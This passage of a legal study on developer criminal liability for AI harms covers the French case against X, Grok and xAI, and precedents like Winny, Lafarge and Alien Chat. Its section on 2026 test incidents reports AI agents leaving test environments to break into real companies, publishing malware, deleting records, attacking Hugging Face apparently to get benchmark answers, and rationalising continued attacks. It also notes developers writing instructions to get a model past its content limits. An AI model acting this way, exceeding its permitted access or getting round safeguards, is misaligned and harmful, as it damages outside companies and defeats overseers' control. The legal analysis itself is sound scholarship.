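On 12 January 2025, the cybercrime section of the Paris prosecutor's office received two reports alleging that X's algorithm had been used for foreign interference. One came from a member of parliament and the other from a senior official at a public institution. The prosecutor's office announced this in July 2025, when it handed the inquiry to the gendarmerie, a national police force (Parquet de Paris, 2025). From then on, the investigation covered individuals as well as the company.

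Prosecutors later widened the case to cover Grok, which answers users' questions publicly on X. In one widely shared French post, Grok wrote that the gas chambers at Auschwitz-Birkenau had been designed for disinfection against typhus. It later posted a correction, citing evidence that the gas had killed more than a million people there, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *French prosecutors pursue charges against Elon Musk, X over child abuse content*. In November 2025 prosecutors added Holocaust denial to the investigation, along with complicity in possessing and distributing sexual images of minors. In January 2026 they added sexual deepfakes, realistic fake images of real people. The people shown included minors and victims of a fire in the Swiss resort of Crans-Montana, according to Reuters' *Why French prosecutors are investigating Elon Musk’s X* (2026).

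Investigators searched X's Paris offices on 3 February 2026, with the EU police agency Europol present. The Parquet de Paris (2026) also invited Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive, to voluntary interviews on 20 April as the platform's *de facto* and formal managers, but neither attended. By then, Britain's data protection regulator was also investigating X and xAI (AP, *Paris prosecutors raid X offices as part of investigation*, 2026).

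On 6 May prosecutors opened a judicial investigation, which put investigating judges in charge. In a statement the next day, the Parquet de Paris (2026) asked the judges to place Musk, Yaccarino, X Corp, xAI and X.AI Holdings under formal investigation (*mise en examen*). At this stage a judge names a person or company as a suspect, but no one has been convicted. If the five ignored a summons, the judges could issue warrants that would also place them under formal investigation.

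The judges had apparently not granted the request by late August. *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse* (Noude, 2026) reports that Brousse, the deputy prosecutor who heads the cybercrime section, was still calling for Musk to be placed under formal investigation in a book due out on 2 September. A child-protection association joined the case as a civil party in June, and no court has convicted anyone.

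Musk denied the original accusations in July 2025 and called the investigation "politically motivated", according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). After the search, he called it a "political attack" (Quartz, 2026). Both descriptions concern the prosecutors' motives and do not address whether the offences took place.

xAI's conduct elsewhere suggests a possible legal defence. In July 2026 it sued a user whom it accused of getting round Grok's safeguards to make illegal images, as Clubic's *Un utilisateur génère des contenus illégaux avec Grok, xAI l'attaque en justice* (2026) reported. In Paris it could similarly argue that the users were the offenders. The difficulty is that experts consulted by the French prosecutors believe that safeguards could have prevented the images.

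### Author or accomplice

In French law, a principal (*auteur*) commits the offence, while an accomplice knowingly helps or induces someone else to commit it. Both face the same maximum penalty. A principal must personally meet every element of the offence, but to prove complicity, prosecutors must show that someone else committed the offence and that the accomplice knowingly helped or induced them to do so.

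The May statement contains nine counts. Prosecutors used the word "complicity" only for the images of minors.

| Alleged offence | Role alleged | What the suspects would probably have to have known |
|---|---|---|
| Possessing and distributing sexual images of minors | Accomplice | That users had or shared such images and that the service was helping them |
| Publishing sexual deepfakes | Author | That the images showed real people who had not consented |
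| Denying crimes against humanity | Author | That the text denied such crimes |
| Running a platform for illicit transactions | Author | That the platform enabled the transactions |
| Distorting the operation of a data-processing system | Author | That they were interfering with how the system worked |
| Fraudulently extracting data | Author | That they had no right to take the data |
| Collecting personal data by unlawful means | Author | That the means were dishonest or unlawful |
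| Processing personal data without adequate security | Author | That the required measures were missing |
| Violating the secrecy of electronic correspondence | Author | That they were intercepting or using private messages without permission |

The last three counts were not on the prosecutors' list in February. The count of distorting a data-processing system goes back to the original complaint about X's algorithm. Prosecutors normally use this offence against hackers, so they would have to persuade a court that a company can unlawfully distort its own system.

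The count about illicit transactions also depends on knowledge, so a platform does not commit this offence merely because some of its users break the law. Prosecutors began investigating Kick, a video-streaming site, for a similar offence in August 2025, after a man known as Jean Pormanove died. The Parquet de Paris (2025) said investigators would examine whether Kick had knowingly provided illicit services.

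*Raid on X's French Offices and Summons of Elon Musk* (2026), by the French law firm DDG, distinguishes two possibilities for the three counts that involve AI output most directly. Grok may have generated unlawful content directly, or it may have helped users to produce and spread it. Either way, one of the companies can be convicted only if one of its organs or representatives committed an offence. If Musk was a *de facto* manager, as alleged, his knowledge could therefore count against a company in which he held no formal office.

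The prosecutors would still have to make a separate case against each suspect. xAI developed Grok, while X Corp runs the network where Grok's replies appeared. Yaccarino left X in July 2025, several months before prosecutors added the counts about Holocaust denial and deepfakes. She has a strong defence to both counts unless prosecutors rely on output from before she left or on decisions she made about Grok while she was there.

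### Images of minors

The users who possessed or shared the images are the principal offenders. To convict X as an accomplice, prosecutors have to show that it knowingly helped them.

Part of their evidence concerns X's software for detecting such images. According to Reuters, X replaced a specialised tool called SAFER with its own system in 2025. Between June and October, X's reports about France to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children fell by 81.4%. This suggests that the new system was missing many images, but it does not prove that anyone at X knew. The evidence would be much stronger if managers had seen the figures and decided to keep the system anyway.

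Complaints about particular accounts or images are better evidence of knowledge, because X could not easily claim ignorance of content it had been asked to remove. The association that joined the case in June can report illegal content to platforms through a priority channel. It told the French regulator Arcom several times that accounts and images remained online after people had reported them, according to e-Enfance's *Pédocriminalité en ligne, contenus sexuels générés par IA* (2026).

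X's best defence is its status as a host. EU law protects a company from liability for content it stores for users, unless it learns that the content is illegal and fails to act promptly. *La justice française repart à l'offensive contre Elon Musk et X* (Godard, 2026) relayed press reports in August 2026 that French magistrates were considering treating X as a co-author of its users' offences. The reports are weak evidence of what the judges will do. Even if X keeps its host status, the protection is a poor fit for Grok's replies, because it covers information that users provide and not content that the company's own system generates.

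French law also covers artificial representations of minors, so prosecutors could argue that xAI itself committed the offence where Grok made the image. In their May statement they alleged only complicity, which fits a case about users' posts better than one about Grok's output.

Other countries' rules on corporate liability are less of an obstacle here than in the hospital case. Italy and Spain include offences involving sexual images of minors among those for which companies can be held liable, and the Japanese statute has a dual liability clause. A developer that could not be convicted in those countries of causing the patient's death could therefore be punished over such images if one of its staff was criminally involved.

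### Sexual deepfakes

Since 2024 the French penal code has made it an offence to show the public or a third party AI-generated sexual content that uses a real person's image without their consent. Italy's newer deepfake offence also punishes publishing or passing on the material. Under these laws, the developer's role depends partly on how its product delivers the image.

Grok posted its replies on X from its own account, so prosecutors can argue that the companies published the deepfakes themselves. The companies can answer that a user chose the photograph and asked for the image. Both arguments may be right, because an offence can have more than one perpetrator.

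A developer whose model returns an image privately would have a better defence. It could argue that only the user had seen the image and that any later publication was the user's decision. Prosecutors might reply that the user is a third party, or charge the developer with complicity in the later publication. To prove complicity, they would have to show that the developer knew what such users were likely to do.

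Nobody at a company sees each image before the model produces it, so knowledge is difficult to prove even when the company is an author. According to Quartz, one allegation is that Musk and X knew how people were using Grok. The experts' opinion that safeguards could have prevented the images shows only that the companies could have acted. The date of each image may therefore matter, because managers knew what Grok was producing once the deepfakes had caused a public outcry, and they would find it harder to describe later images as an accident. In the leather-spray case, the German courts similarly distinguished between conduct before and after the directors' meeting.

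In March 2026 the prosecutors also told US authorities of a much more serious suspicion, that the deepfake controversy might have been "deliberately orchestrated" to raise the value of X and xAI before a stock market listing planned for June, as Fortune (2026) reported. Proof of such a plan would largely settle the question of intent, but the suspected plan is not one of the nine counts, and the prosecutors have published no evidence that establishes it. Musk welcomed a report that US officials had refused to help the French investigators, writing "This needs to stop", according to CP24 (2026).

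### Holocaust denial and the exemption for companies

The companies have a simpler defence to the denial count. Article 24 bis of France's 1881 press law makes it an offence to deny crimes against humanity (Legifrance, *Loi du 29 juillet 1881 sur la liberté de la presse*, 2018). Article 43-1 of that law excludes corporate liability for offences covered by its special rules on who is responsible. Article 93-4 of the 1982 audiovisual communication law contains a matching exemption that applies online.

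French courts enforce the exemption. In a case from Corsica, an appeal court acquitted an association of a press offence because Article 43-1 exempted it from criminal liability. The Cour de cassation later held that prosecuting someone who cannot be liable does not interrupt the time limit for prosecuting others. That limit is one year for Holocaust denial, so prosecutors who pursued only a company could also run out of time to prosecute the individuals.

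X Corp, xAI and X.AI Holdings are therefore unlikely to be convicted on this count, even though the prosecutors' statement does not distinguish them from Musk and Yaccarino. But the right individual is hard to identify. Under the 1982 law, the first person liable is the director of publication, normally the legal representative of the company that provides the service. If no director can be prosecuted, the author of the message is next, followed by the service's producer. These rules apply to people who hold a formal post or wrote the text, so Musk's alleged position as a *de facto* manager may not be enough to make him liable.

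The director is automatically treated as the principal offender only if the message was fixed before publication. A newspaper article meets this condition because an editor can read it first. Prosecutors could argue that Grok's text was also complete before it appeared on X. The defence would reply that nobody had a chance to check it in those few seconds, and this argument seems closer to the reason for the rule.

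The prosecution would then need a human author. A user who deliberately prompted Grok to deny the Holocaust might qualify, but a user who asked a neutral question would not. Grok cannot be the author in law, and its developers did not choose the words. That leaves the producer, but the Conseil constitutionnel ruled in 2011 that a website's producer is not liable merely because the site carries other people's messages that the producer did not know about beforehand.

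Prosecutors have one argument for holding the companies liable despite the exemption. Article 93-4 exempts them only from liability for offences to which these rules on responsibility apply. If a court held that the rules do not apply to automatically generated messages, it could also hold that the exemption does not apply. The argument is ingenious but risky, because it would use a gap in the rules to extend criminal liability.

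The exemption might also help the companies on other counts, because some provisions on sexual images of minors refer to the press rules for offences committed through the printed or audiovisual press. X would have to persuade a court that a social network qualifies as press of either kind, which is doubtful.

The French legislature designed these rules for publications with an editor who could be held responsible. When applied to a chatbot, they may protect the company that built it and profited from it, leaving prosecutors to look for an individual to hold responsible, even though that person never saw the post.

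### Winny and tools with lawful uses

Most crimes that people commit with AI models do not involve illegal output. Instructions for testing a computer network may be lawful even if a criminal uses them to attack a hospital. The developer is then an accomplice only if it knowingly helped with the attack. Since almost any useful tool can help a criminal, courts have to decide how much a supplier must know to be an accomplice.

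Japan's leading case concerns Winny, an anonymous file-sharing program. Isamu Kaneko, a researcher at the University of Tokyo, released it for free in 2002 and kept improving it. Two users distributed games and films without permission, and prosecutors charged Kaneko with aiding their copyright infringement. The Kyoto District Court fined him ¥1.5 million in 2006, but the Osaka High Court acquitted him in 2009. The Supreme Court upheld the acquittal in December 2011 by four votes to one.

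The Osaka judges had held that a supplier is guilty only if they encourage people to use the software solely or mainly for infringement. The Supreme Court considered this too narrow. It held that someone who supplies software with both lawful and unlawful uses can be guilty of aiding an infringement in either of two situations:

- the supplier knows of and accepts a specific infringement that someone is about to commit with the software; or
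- it is highly likely that more than an exceptional few of the people who obtain the software will use it to infringe copyright, and the supplier knows and accepts this.

In each situation, someone must then commit an infringement. A general possibility of misuse is not enough, partly because the court did not want to discourage software development.

Winny met the objective part of the second condition, since roughly 40% of the files on its network appeared to be copyrighted works shared without permission. But the majority was not satisfied that Kaneko had known and accepted that so many people would use it unlawfully. He had presented Winny as a technical experiment and warned users not to exchange illegal files. Justice Otani dissented because he thought Kaneko had recognised this likelihood and kept releasing the software without taking steps to limit infringement.

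In the hospital case, the developer would probably be acquitted of complicity under either condition. The release committee did not know of a specific attack, and only a tiny proportion of a general-purpose model's users attack hospitals. The outcome could be different if the developer used a criminal forum to sell a separate model with its safeguards removed, because a large share of the buyers would probably be planning crimes.

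The Winny test, however, concerns copyright and depends on the proportion of users who break the law. That proportion is a poor measure of danger when one user in a million can kill someone. A court might adapt the test to serious violence, but it would have to explain how a rare event can be "highly likely" to result from supplying the tool. Negligence suits this kind of risk better because it can take account of how severe the harm would be.

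### Neutral acts in German law

German lawyers discuss the same problem as one of "neutral acts", ordinary professional conduct that happens to help a criminal. Typical examples are a taxi driver who takes a burglar to a house and a shopkeeper who sells the burglar a screwdriver. Some scholars would exempt everyone who follows the normal rules of a lawful occupation. Others think a person who knowingly helps a burglar should not escape punishment because it was part of their job.

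The Bundesgerichtshof follows a middle course, based largely on the work of the criminal lawyer Claus Roxin. If the customer's only aim is to commit a crime and the supplier knows it, the supplier's help loses its everyday character and is punishable. If the supplier merely thinks that a crime is possible, the help is generally lawful. It is punishable, however, if the supplier recognises such a high risk of crime that they have, in effect, made it their business to support someone obviously inclined to commit one. In 2000 the court applied these principles to bank staff who had helped customers move money abroad anonymously, and held that the staff could be guilty of aiding tax evasion.

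This test depends more on the particular customer than the Winny test does. The developer in the hospital case knew that some unknown user might attack a hospital, a general possibility of the kind German courts normally tolerate. A manager would be in a very different position if the monitoring team had found a user openly preparing such an attack and the manager had left the account active to keep the customer.

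A service provider that is not complicit in a killing can still be guilty of causing the death by negligence, like the father in the Winnenden case. In 2016 a gunman killed nine people in Munich with a pistol he had bought through an anonymous online forum. A court in Karlsruhe sentenced the forum's operator to six years in prison in 2018 for aiding illegal weapons sales and causing the deaths by negligence, and the Bundesgerichtshof upheld the conviction. The operator had set up a section of the forum for weapons, which has no obvious equivalent in a general-purpose model.

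### Lafarge and knowledge without a shared purpose

A supplier may know that a customer is committing crimes but want only to make money. France's highest court considered this situation in September 2021, in a case against the cement company Lafarge. Lafarge's Syrian subsidiary had allegedly paid several million dollars to armed groups, including Islamic State, to keep a factory running during the civil war. An appeal court had dropped the accusation of complicity in crimes against humanity because it found that Lafarge had not intended to take part in such crimes.

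The Cour de cassation overturned that decision. An accomplice must know that others are committing or about to commit crimes against humanity and must help them, but need not share their aims or belong to their organisation. The judges held that knowingly paying millions of dollars to an organisation with an exclusively criminal purpose was enough for complicity, even if the company was only pursuing its business. The ruling let the investigation continue but did not establish Lafarge's guilt. In January 2024 the court again allowed the complicity accusation to stand. A trial that opened in Paris in November 2025 concerned a different offence, financing terrorism.

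Under the ruling, an AI company in France cannot defend itself by arguing that it provided help only for commercial reasons. If a developer knowingly gave a criminal group a customised model for attacking hospitals, its managers' regret over the attacks would not matter. But the ruling does not make a general awareness of misuse enough to meet the knowledge requirement. Lafarge's alleged payments went to an identified group whose crimes were notorious, while a frontier developer serves millions of people, most of whom it has no reason to suspect.

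### Alien Chat

Prosecutors in Shanghai prosecuted app developers over obscene conversations without treating the users as the main offenders. The app, Alien Chat, was an AI companion that connected users to a large language model. In September 2025 a district court convicted two of its developers of producing obscene material for profit and sentenced one to four years in prison and the other to 18 months. It found that they had written instructions to get the model past its limits on sexual content. The Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court heard their appeal in January 2026 and adjourned without a ruling.

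Chinese law also recognises "unit crime", under which companies and other organisations can be guilty of offences that a statute expressly extends to them. The court normally fines the organisation and punishes the managers and employees directly responsible.

The defence had a reasonable argument that the conversations were private and that users had steered them towards sex. The instructions weakened this argument because they showed what the developers wanted the app to do. That finding also distinguishes the app's developers from the developer of the underlying model, whose limits they had tried to remove. If the appeal court decides that the instructions were meant only to make the characters more lifelike, the conviction will be much harder to defend.

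### Evidence that weak safeguards were deliberate

The Alien Chat developers changed a model's behaviour so that it would produce a certain kind of content, whereas Kaneko released a general tool and told people not to misuse it. A frontier developer's decisions may fall anywhere between these cases. If a safeguard fails, that proves little about intent, because a determined user can defeat even a carefully designed filter. It is more useful to have evidence of why the safeguard was weak and what managers did when they found out.

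Two American lawsuits against SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, show what such evidence might look like. In November, Virginia and Oregon accused the makers of Grok of deliberately using weak safeguards to attract customers to a product that lagged behind its rivals, according to Le Fil IA's *Des États américains poursuivent SpaceX en justice à propos des deepfakes* (2026), which summarizes reporting by Wired. Virginia alleges that they saw sexual images of real people, including children, as a market opportunity. The complaints also cite safety instructions to "assume good faith" and not to take the words "teenage" and "girl" as necessarily referring to a minor.

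These are allegations in civil cases, and the instructions may have innocent explanations. "Teenage" can describe an 18-year-old, and a filter that treated every user as a criminal would be useless. The instructions would be more damaging if other documents showed that staff had warned of illegal images and that managers had kept the wording to increase use. French prosecutors could use such documents to prove knowledge on the deepfake count and to help prove complicity in users' offences.

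A developer's rules against misuse are evidence in its favour, as Kaneko's warnings were, but a court should also ask whether the developer enforced those rules. xAI's lawsuit against a user is some evidence of enforcement. It would be weaker evidence if the company had pursued one user while leaving the same kind of image available to everyone else.

In the hospital case, complicity would be very difficult to prove because the developer had a filter and did not want an attack. The result might change if the committee had weakened the filter because hackers were paying customers, or had kept serving a particular group after learning that it was planning attacks. If the committee merely launched too early because it honestly but carelessly trusted the filter, prosecutors would have to rely on negligence instead.

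## Intrusions by AI agents that no person intended

In the hospital case, a human user decides to attack the hospital. In 2026, several developers disclosed that AI agents, which are models that work through long tasks with little supervision, had broken into other companies' computers during security tests. No person had chosen those targets. Breaking into a computer is a crime in all eight countries only if somebody intends it, so there may be no offender to prosecute.

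### The incidents of 2026

In July, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude entered outside organisations' systems. In September it added a fourth in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Each time, Claude's task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in the test environment, which an outside firm had built, left the connection open.

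In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malware in a public repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used what it obtained to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model stopped its attack after concluding that the systems were real.

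Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. By September it had concluded that the models were also at fault, because they had read the evidence selectively in favour of continuing and had taken harmful actions to finish the task. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done. It believed that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated from the internet as planned.

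Meta gave a similar explanation in August. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta says its AI model hacked another company*, reports that during tests by the security firm Irregular, a misconfiguration let a Meta model reach the internet and exploit a flaw in another company's service. Irregular had also built Anthropic's test environment. In September 2026, The Indian Express reported a case at Google in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*. The UK AI Security Institute's incident differed because the institute had given the agents internet access on purpose. The institute contained the activity within about an hour of discovering it.

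In the largest incident, in July, OpenAI's agents left a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Stanciuc's *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (2026), the attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face got in touch days later. KIberblick's *Kalifornien verklagt OpenAI nach Agenten-Hack* (2026) adds that about 700 agents took part, apparently to find the answers to a benchmark.

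Boursorama's *Incident OpenAI* (2026) reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said companies behind such systems should be open to legal action. But he ruled out suing because his company of 200 people had neither the money nor the time, according to La Télé's *Une ONG poursuit OpenAI après le piratage de Hugging Face* (2026). A campaign group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, filed a civil suit against OpenAI in September, and California's attorney general filed another in November. OpenAI says that the first suit has no merit and that the second singles it out.

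### Computer-access offences

The table compares the basic offences in four countries. It assumes that the computers under attack are in the country concerned.

| Country | What the offender must do | Required state of mind | Can the company be punished? |
|---|---|---|---|
| France (penal code, Article 323-1) | Enter or remain in a data-processing system | "Fraudulently", meaning with knowledge that they have no right to be there | Yes |
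| Germany (Criminal Code, section 202a) | Gain access to specially protected data by overcoming the protection | Intent | By a fine only |
| Japan (Act on unauthorised computer access) | Use another person's credentials, or a command that gets round access controls, over a network | Intent | No, because the Act has no dual liability clause |
| Indonesia (Criminal Code, Article 332) | Access another person's computer or electronic system by any means | Intent, and no right to do so | Yes |

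None of these offences can be committed through negligence. French law raises the penalty if the intruder deletes or alters data, even by accident, but only if the access itself was fraudulent. The fact that Opus 4.7 deleted records would therefore not help a French prosecutor who could not prove fraudulent access.

The engineers who ran the tests intended an attack only on a fictional target inside a closed network. An engineer who wrongly believes that a test is isolated does not intend to enter a stranger's computer, just as a person who fires at what they take to be a dummy does not intend to kill, even if they should have checked.

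The legal position would be very different if an unintended intrusion killed someone. If an agent escaped from a test and disabled a hospital, and a patient died as a result, prosecutors could charge the people responsible for the test with causing death by negligence, which requires no intent. The defence would also lose one of its best arguments, that a user freely chose to commit the crime, because no user made that choice.

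German prosecutors also need a complaint from the victim to pursue an offence under section 202a, unless they find a special public interest in the case. If the victim reacted as Hugging Face did, a prosecution could depend on whether prosecutors found such an interest.

### Why the model's conduct does not supply the intent

Because an AI model is not a legal person, a court cannot attribute its conduct to the company as it would an employee's. A further objection, which Weigend makes in *Forms of Robot Liability*, is that a company's liability for its staff depends on a blameworthy human decision, which a machine's behaviour lacks. A company, by contrast, can make decisions through its organs, and its managers can respond to punishment by changing how it works.

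The legal scholars Monika Simmler and Nora Markwalder disagree that responsibility requires free will. On their theory, the law can hold responsible anything that society treats as bound by its norms, which may one day include robots. Weigend concedes that nobody can disprove such a prediction, but thinks it unlikely that people will come to expect robots to obey norms and want them punished when they don't.

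Even a court that accepted the theory would have trouble deciding what a model intended. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic reran the model from various points in the incident and varied the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but made little difference to its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In July, Anthropic had used the model's written reasoning to make claims about what Claude believed, and it now says that it should not have made them so strongly.

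In its reasoning, Opus 4.7 correctly identified the target as a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. A human tester who made this mistake could defend a charge of intentional unauthorised access by saying that they thought they had permission. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

### Accepting a known possibility

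Lawyers in Germany, Japan and Indonesia generally treat *dolus eventualis* as a form of intent, so a prosecutor there would not have to prove that anyone at the developer wanted a break-in.

This would not work on the facts Anthropic and Meta have described, because their staff thought the agents had no internet connection, and people cannot accept a danger they have not noticed. Knowing in general that agents sometimes misbehave is too vague, for the reason Sachoulidou gives about AI and intent.

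According to California's complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. *La Californie poursuit OpenAI pour défaut de sécurité de ses IA* (La Télé, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general called the attack "completely foreseeable" and accused OpenAI of choosing to test models it knew to be dangerous in a defective environment. Foreseeability alone would prove only negligence. KIberblick reports that the complaint also alleges OpenAI missed or ignored warning signs in the preceding weeks. A criminal court would need to know which, because staff who missed the signs were careless at worst, whereas a manager who understood them and carried on may have accepted the risk of a break-in.

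OpenAI could answer that it had no reason to accept an intrusion, because if the agents were looking for the benchmark's answers, their success would have spoiled the test. This supports the defence but is not conclusive, since German courts can also find intent where someone puts up with an unwanted result to achieve another goal, such as meeting a release date.

A repeat intrusion would be easier to prosecute because the developers now know much more. In Anthropic's replication of a misconfigured test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models behaved similarly about 30% of the time. Because a model's tendency to attack does no harm on a closed network, the prosecution would also have to prove that somebody doubted the network was closed, for example with a message telling engineers to start the test despite a known fault in the network's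 isolation.

French law does not generally count acceptance of a possibility as intent, so this route is largely unavailable there. But the French offence covers remaining in a system as well as entering it, which helps prosecutors. If a manager learned that an agent was inside a stranger's network and let it finish the exercise, the manager would have the necessary knowledge from the time of learning this. The disclosed incidents do not fit this pattern. OpenAI, for instance, says it learned of the Hugging Face attack only after the attack was over.

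### Supervision, data security and strict liability

Section 130, the German offence of failing to supervise staff, requires someone in the business to commit a punishable breach. An AI agent cannot commit one, and an engineer who carelessly leaves a connection open does not commit a computer-access offence. Section 130 therefore provides no additional basis for liability on the facts of the Anthropic and Meta incidents.

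Fining the company for a director's failure of supervision could be the most practical German route if such an intrusion happened again. If one engineer knew that the isolation was faulty and ran the agents anyway, the engineer might have committed the intentional offence. Prosecutors could then fine the company if a director had negligently failed to have such tests checked, even if nobody in senior management had accepted the possibility of a break-in.

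France has separate offences for failing to protect personal data. Article 226-17 of the penal code punishes people who process such data without the security measures that EU law requires. It most naturally applies to the company that suffered the intrusion, if its protection was poor. The developer could be a defendant when its agents bring personal data back, as Opus 4.7 did. Even then, a developer that did not know it had the data could argue that it had not decided to process them. Article 226-17 does not mention negligence, so the general rule in Article 121-3 requires intent.

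The charge would be more realistic against a developer that discovered the data and knowingly left them in files open to all its staff. It would not require a second break-in, but it would punish the developer for leaving the data accessible, not for the intrusion.

Strict liability would remove the need to prove intent, but only a statute can create it. Article 37 of the Indonesian Code lets the legislature do so for particular offences, but Article 332, on computer access, expressly requires intent. In France, only *contraventions*, the least serious class of offences, can generally be punished without proof of fault, and the computer-access offence is not one of them. Strict liability would not apply to a repeat intrusion in either country unless the legislature first changed the law.

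Regulators have more scope to act, because the European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models for negligent breaches of the AI Act. Stegmüller reports in *Hugging-Face-Hack* that the AI Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for detailed information about incidents in their security tests. A developer could object that the Act generally excludes testing before a model goes on the market. This objection is serious in Anthropic's case, because it ran the tests as part of its checks before release.

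### Treating the agent as an instrument

Some lawyers would treat an AI agent as a tool that people use. Criminal law already treats some people similarly. Someone who tricks a courier into delivering a bomb is guilty of the bombing, and the courier is an "innocent agent". *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) discusses this principle in relation to AI agents that hire unsuspecting people to carry out parts of a crime. The campaign group's civil suit rests on the related idea that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

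The comparison works for a user who orders an agent to rob a bank. It does not work for the test incidents, because the person who sends the courier intends the bombing, while nobody at the developers intended to attack a real company. Calling the agent a developer's tool does not prove that intent. Weigend adds that investigators may be unable to find out how the machine came to do harm or whether anyone was at fault.

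Krook would go further and make developers strictly liable for public harm and systemic risks. This proposal fits English and American law, on which Krook mainly relies, better than legal systems that require personal guilt.

Weigend proposes a special statute under which a company would be liable for its machines roughly as it is for its employees. The company would be liable only if it controlled the machine, benefited from its work, and was at least negligent in training, testing or supervising it. Weigend takes the meaning of control from the American scholar Mihailis Diamantis, who lists the power to design an algorithm, modify it, override it or switch it off. Weigend compares the company to a dog owner, who cannot predict everything the dog will do but can fairly be held liable for harm that proper training would have prevented.

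This would fit the test incidents much better, since the developers controlled the agents and ran the tests for their own benefit. The case for liability would be strongest after a repeated incident, because Weigend considers liability most clearly justified when the machine has already shown a tendency to cause harm. The statute would still have to specify whether the developer or an outside firm that built the faulty environment is liable. Weigend's main worry is that the threat of punishment could discourage useful technology, so he rejects liability without negligence.

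### Inferring intent from a company's systems

Another approach is to look for intent in the company itself. The Australian legal scholar Elise Bant argues that a company's systems, policies and practices reveal what it intends. If a bank's software charges dead customers fees year after year, and the bank keeps using it, a court need not find a manager who wanted to cheat them. Under this theory, a court could treat a testing programme that regularly let agents run unconfined as evidence that the developer intended the break-ins.

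Intent is hard to infer from a company's systems because they can produce results that nobody designed them to produce. One misconfigured test looks like a mistake, and calling it intentional would erase the difference between intent and negligence. More than 80 losses of control would be better evidence of intent, particularly if the developer had recorded each one and left its procedures unchanged. But a French court would still need to find that an organ or representative of the company committed an offence, and the ban on extending criminal statutes by analogy would make judges cautious about finding intent in a procedure. They could more easily use the company's systems as evidence of what particular managers knew.

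### An offence of unsafe deployment

Legislators could instead punish developers for creating the danger. *AI Systems and Criminal Liability* discusses an offence of releasing an AI system that can keep learning without limit and lacks sufficient safeguards. Prosecutors would not have to prove that the release caused any particular harm. Sachoulidou warns that such an offence might hold back systems that improve with use and extend criminal law to matters that other rules could handle. Most EU countries also produce few AI systems, so their legislatures may lack the expertise to define the offence. Sachoulidou still favours some criminal regulation over leaving victims without a remedy.

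An offence of unsafe release would not cover these incidents, because the agents escaped during tests. Italy's new offence of omitting safety measures probably would not either, because it covers only high-risk systems. A better fit would be an offence of running an agent that has its safeguards off and instructions to attack, without checking that it cannot reach outside systems. The prosecution could prove this from the network settings and the record of checks, regardless of what the model wrote about simulations.

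The main objection is that developers might respond by running fewer of the tests that show them whether a model is dangerous. Punishing only the failure to check a test's isolation would reduce this risk. Testers who deliberately allow internet access, as the UK AI Security Institute did, would need a separate rule, because checking isolation would be pointless in their tests.

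## Reaching a developer in another country

Most frontier developers are American or Chinese. In the hospital case, the release committee met in the United States, and the servers that ran the model may have been there too. A court elsewhere can try the developer only if its law treats the offence as local or makes an exception for offences committed abroad. Even then, prosecutors may be unable to reach the evidence, defendants and money they need.

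### Where the offence takes place

The French rules come from the *Code pénal*. The other three countries' rules are similar.

| Country | Provision | When the offence is local |
|---|---|---|
| France | Article 113-2 | One of its constituent elements took place in France |
| France | Article 113-2-1 | Someone used an electronic network to commit it against a resident of France or a company with its seat there |
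| Germany | Criminal Code, sections 3 and 9 | The offender acted or should have acted in Germany, or a result that is part of the offence occurred there |
| Japan | Penal Code, Article 1 | Someone committed it in Japan; courts accept part of the conduct, or the result, as enough |
| Indonesia | Criminal Code, Article 4 | Someone committed it in Indonesia, or its consequences occurred there |

Death is an element of the offence of causing death by negligence, so if the patient dies in one of these countries, its courts have jurisdiction wherever the committee met. This also applies if the developer published the model's weights and the user ran a copy on a laptop.

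Some rules also cover offences abroad. Indonesia's protective rule, in Article 5, applies to offences against certain national interests, including the security of electronic communication systems. France can prosecute if a French citizen dies in a foreign hospital, but under Article 113-8 the public prosecutor must normally bring the case, after a complaint by the family or an official report from the country concerned.

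Illegal text is more difficult, because people can read it everywhere. The Cour de cassation (2023) reviewed a man's conviction for glorifying terrorism in tweets he had posted from Algeria. It held that access from France is not enough to place such an offence there, and that something else must connect the text to France. The court upheld the conviction because the tweets were in French and some of them attacked France. Grok's post about the gas chambers was also in French, so prosecutors could make a similar argument in the Paris case. Article 113-2-1 gives them an easier route for sexual deepfakes, because these have an identifiable victim who may live in France.

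German law reaches less far in such cases. In a 2016 case about Holocaust denial at a conference in Switzerland, the Bundesgerichtshof held that a mere capacity to disturb the peace in Germany is not a "result" under section 9. The legislature has since extended the law to some content posted abroad, but only if the offender is German or has their livelihood in Germany, a condition few employees of an American developer would meet.

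### Hosted models and open weights

A developer that hosts its model sends each answer to the user. In 2014, Japan's Supreme Court ruled on a site from which customers in Japan had downloaded obscene videos stored on a server in the United States. The defence argued that the customers had fetched the files themselves. The court held that the operators had distributed the videos, because a customer's click only triggered a transmission that the operators had intended. A developer's automatic replies to users in Japan could likewise count as its own transmissions, although the site's operators had chosen the videos and nobody at a developer chooses a particular answer.

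A developer that releases open weights may do nothing after the upload. If a user in Japan then generates illegal images, the user commits the offence and the developer's staff can at most be accomplices. Japan still has jurisdiction over them, because its Supreme Court held in 1994 that Article 1 covers a person who helps from abroad with a crime in Japan. French and German law take the same approach to accomplices. The difficulty, as in the Winny case, is proving that staff who published a file worldwide knew enough about the user's plans.

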